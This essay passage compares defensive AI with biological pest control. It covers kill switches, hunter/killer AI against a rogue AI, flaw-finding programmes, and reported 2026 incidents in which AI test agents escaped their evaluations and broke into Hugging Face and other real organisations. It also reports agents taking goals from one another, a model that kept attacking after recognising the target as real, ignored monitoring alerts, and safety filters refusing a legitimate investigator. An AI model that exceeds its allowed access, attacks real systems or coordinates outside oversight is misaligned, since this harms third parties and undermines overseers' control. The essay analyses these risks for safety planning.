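A kill switch might also fail because the vermin modify themselves. Suppose there are ten million copies, and a random change has broken the switch in one of every 100,000. When people send the signal, all but 100 copies stop. If the survivors double every day, there will be ten million again in about 17 days, all with the broken switch, and a second signal will do nothing. Similarly, Australia's rabbits recovered from two viruses partly because the survivors passed on their resistance.

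Vermeer suspects that the hunter/killer AI could not compete without the independence that makes the rogue AI dangerous, and an AI with that independence might become a second threat. But the hunter/killer AI's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. This advantage might let a more restrained AI win.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) agrees that a hunter/killer AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its opponent, but suggests using it later in the response. AI tools do not immediately cut off the networks, data centres and electricity that a rogue AI needs, so people should do that first and then use the tools to remove whatever is left. That order would also limit where a hunter/killer AI could go if it malfunctioned.

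Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. The paper concludes that none of the three is reliable, so preventing the crisis matters most.

### Defensive AI in use

Much of the defensive AI that organizations were using in 2026 searched software for flaws so that people could fix them. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company then extended access, subject to conditions, to about 150 more organizations.

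Some partners used the results quickly. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a comparable scan. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

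Elsewhere, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, and the Cloud Security Alliance counts only 97 confirmed patches, or 6%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge the programme, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. After five months, the claimed number of fixes had risen to 421. The security company VulnCheck could not reconcile that figure with Anthropic's public records, although it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

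Even an accurate count of flaws would not show how many attacks the programme prevented. Supporters of the predatory snails made a similar mistake when they counted dead pests without measuring the damage to crops.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, showed the risks of finding a flaw before everyone can fix it. The flaws could let a stranger take over a server, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. OpenAI said AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainers had scheduled an announcement, but news of the flaws leaked a day early.

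The leak does not explain the first known attack. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes. AI may still have found the flaws first, but at least one attacker tried to exploit them before website owners had a fix.

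AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that it may also make unrepaired servers easier to attack. Many owners took their websites offline as a precaution, so the shutdowns are not evidence of hacking. Knowledge of the flaws spread and nobody could withdraw it, though the AI itself did not spread.

AI has also defended against another AI. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI model sorting security alerts helped detect the break-in. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. They closed the way in, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The AI that analysed the attack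 ran on the company's own computers and did not have to spread.

### The AI agents that escaped from tests

The attacker turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that their task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. For 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and other outside services.

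Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude gained access to the real systems of outside organizations. In these runs too, the task was to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information.

None of the AI agents in these incidents had a defensive task, so the incidents are not examples of a defender harming those it was meant to protect. The agents are more like insects that escape from quarantine during testing. But the skills they used are also useful for defence, and the way they ended up attacking the wrong systems is relevant to any AI that searches for targets.

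In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked something else. In one, it attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In the other, it scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* similarly attacked native thistles where no musk thistle grew.

Claude's instructions also wrongly stated that it had no internet access, so it treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued its attack even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models are safer.

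*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. On the record, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests.

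### Comparing the features

Most defensive AI in use lacks the traits that made the worst biological control agents so destructive, whereas Vermeer's proposals would have several of them:

| Feature | Wolfsnail or cane toad | Most defensive AI in 2026 | Digital vermin or hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Breeds without help | No; people decide how many copies to run | Yes |
| Breadth of action | Eats many kinds of animal | Broad abilities, but limited access | Any computer it can enter |
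| Dependence on the threat | Low; can live on other prey | None; runs as long as someone pays for it | None for vermin, which need only computing power |
| Change after release | Evolves | Changes with updates and with what it reads | Vermin modify themselves |
| Testing | Little or none before release | Easy to repeat, but can mislead | Hard to do realistically before a crisis |
| Recall | No reliable method | Operators can switch it off | Uncertain |

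Whether a defensive AI copies itself makes the biggest difference. An AI that scans software for a company does not multiply when it succeeds, and it stops when the company stops running it. The closest biological equivalent is a greenhouse predator that cannot survive the winter outdoors.

Breadth is harder to judge. A general-purpose AI model can write an attack as well as a repair. People keep it to one job by limiting what it can access. Biologists make a similar distinction between the species an insect can live on and those it attacks in the field. In Anthropic's tests, a misconfigured internet connection greatly widened what Claude could reach without changing its abilities. Someone therefore has to check an AI's connections as well as test its abilities.

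An effective specialist insect becomes scarce as its target declines, but neither kind of AI would. This hardly matters for a software scanner, because its owner can stop paying for it. If digital vermin helped to destroy the rogue AI, however, they would gain its share of the computing power and could become more numerous after the crisis than during it.

What an AI model has learned in training normally stays fixed until its developer changes it, so the model doesn't evolve in use as the cane toad did, but its behaviour can still change quickly. OpenAI found that its agents adopted goals from messages other agents had left them. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group.

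Researchers can test an AI far more often than they can test an insect, since nobody could obtain 141,006 rare caterpillars for a feeding trial. But a test predicts little if the AI mistakes the real world for a simulation, and in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm.

Switching off an AI is much easier than trapping 32,000 mongooses, but somebody has to realize it is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI began shutting down the runs on 19 July, 22 days later, and then isolated the model mainly responsible. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found signs of a problem, but the earliest incident dated back to April.

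Shutting down an AI also doesn't undo what it has already done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real computers ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security system removed it. Similarly, when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, that didn't undo the damage the update had already caused.

### Deceived, stolen or turned to attack

An AI defender has some weaknesses that a snail or toad does not, because it has to examine material that attackers can design to mislead it. One of the 15 computers that ran Claude's package belonged to a security company, which used the computer to install new packages and check them for malicious code. This security check exposed the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into its systems.

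An AI that reads attackers' messages might also follow instructions in them. OpenAI's agents did not always distrust the goals they received from each other. There is little reason to assume a defensive AI would always do better with goals it receives from attackers.

Attackers may also gain access to a defensive AI. Within days of the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorized group had reached the model through a supplier (Jungco 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). Anthropic can shut off that kind of access, but it could not recall a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's computers.

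Attackers can sometimes use an AI without stealing it. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) describes an espionage operation that used Claude to automate much of its hacking and breached a small number of organizations. Claude is a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated defender, but finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. An AI can therefore do harm without spreading or malfunctioning if the wrong people use it.

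### Which base rate applies

Well under 1% of biological control introductions have had well-documented effects on native populations, and carefully tested specialists have a particularly good record. A supporter of defensive AI could reasonably point out that an AI scanning its owner's software should be safer still, since it can't breed. On this view, the cane toad should not put people off useful tools. Too much caution also does harm, as Hawaii's narrow rescue of the wiliwili tree suggests.

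The opposing argument is that the average outcome doesn't show how bad the worst cases were. The mongoose, the wolfsnail and the cane toad all had broad diets, spread by themselves and were released in new countries with little or no testing. A self-copying AI that could enter any computer, and that people released in an emergency, would share all three traits. The record of specialist wasps would be a poor basis for predicting its behaviour, and the disruptive counter-worm Welchia is a closer precedent.

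Both arguments are sound because they concern different kinds of AI. The low rate of harm is reassuring about tools that stay under their owners' control (apart from the dangers of deception and theft), but not about digital vermin or a hunter/killer AI.

Even for tools that do not spread, a low failure rate can produce many incidents. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The tasks were offensive and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so this is not an estimate for defensive AI. But if a defensive AI broke into the wrong system at that rate, a company giving it 1,000 tasks a day would have an incident about every three and a half weeks. A thousand such companies would have about 43 incidents a day in total.

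Vermeer's proposals are for an emergency in which ordinary safety standards might not apply. Suppose that people have a 20% chance of stopping a rogue AI without help and a 30% chance with a hunter/killer AI, but that the hunter/killer AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the threat is certainly real, releasing the hunter/killer AI gives a 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%, chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the release is worthwhile.

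The answer can change if the threat might be a false alarm:

| Probability that the threat is real | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a release | Chance with a release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 61.8% |
| 37% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 10% | 92% | 88.4% |

With these invented numbers, releasing the AI makes a catastrophe more likely unless officials are at least 37% sure that the threat is real. Officials who released predatory snails during an outbreak could be certain that the giant African snail was there. Officials deciding whether to release the AI would also have to estimate the 5% figure without having seen such an AI in use.

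### Whether careful defenders can win

Restraint might also make defensive AI too weak to be useful. A company's AI normally needs the owner's permission to enter a computer, has to obey the law and should avoid damaging anything else. An attacking AI can ignore these limits and steal computing power. It can also keep trying until it finds one way in, so the defenders have to protect them all. If the attacker is also faster, a defender that waits for approval may always respond too late.

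The attack on Hugging Face provides some support for this argument. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company had begun with a model from a leading American developer. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards.

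Hugging Face needed a capable model that would accept its data, and it found one. It did not need a defender that broke the law or spread by itself. The company advises other organizations to choose and check such a model before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

The slow repairs in Project Glasswing are also weak evidence for giving defensive AI more freedom. The AI had found the flaws, but people needed time to verify and patch them. An AI that installed patches without asking would be faster, but it could cause the same kind of disruption as Welchia. Defenders also have advantages that attackers lack, including money, the cooperation of owners and legal access to large data centres. Nobody knows whether these advantages would be enough against a much more capable AI.

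Another option is to make computers and infrastructure harder to attack, so that no defender has to chase the attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal of this kind. Its main advantage is that stronger defences would work against any dangerous AI, whoever built or used it. The commentary argues that the proposed safeguards may not be strong enough, since humans have already defeated many of them. Protecting every weapon, power station and water supply could also take years, and many decision-makers are not yet convinced that the danger is real.

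Gruetzemacher is more hopeful and argues that infrastructure work can begin immediately and is politically easier than slowing AI development. Western Australia's untested barrier against cane toads similarly relies on infrastructure rather than a second animal to hunt them.
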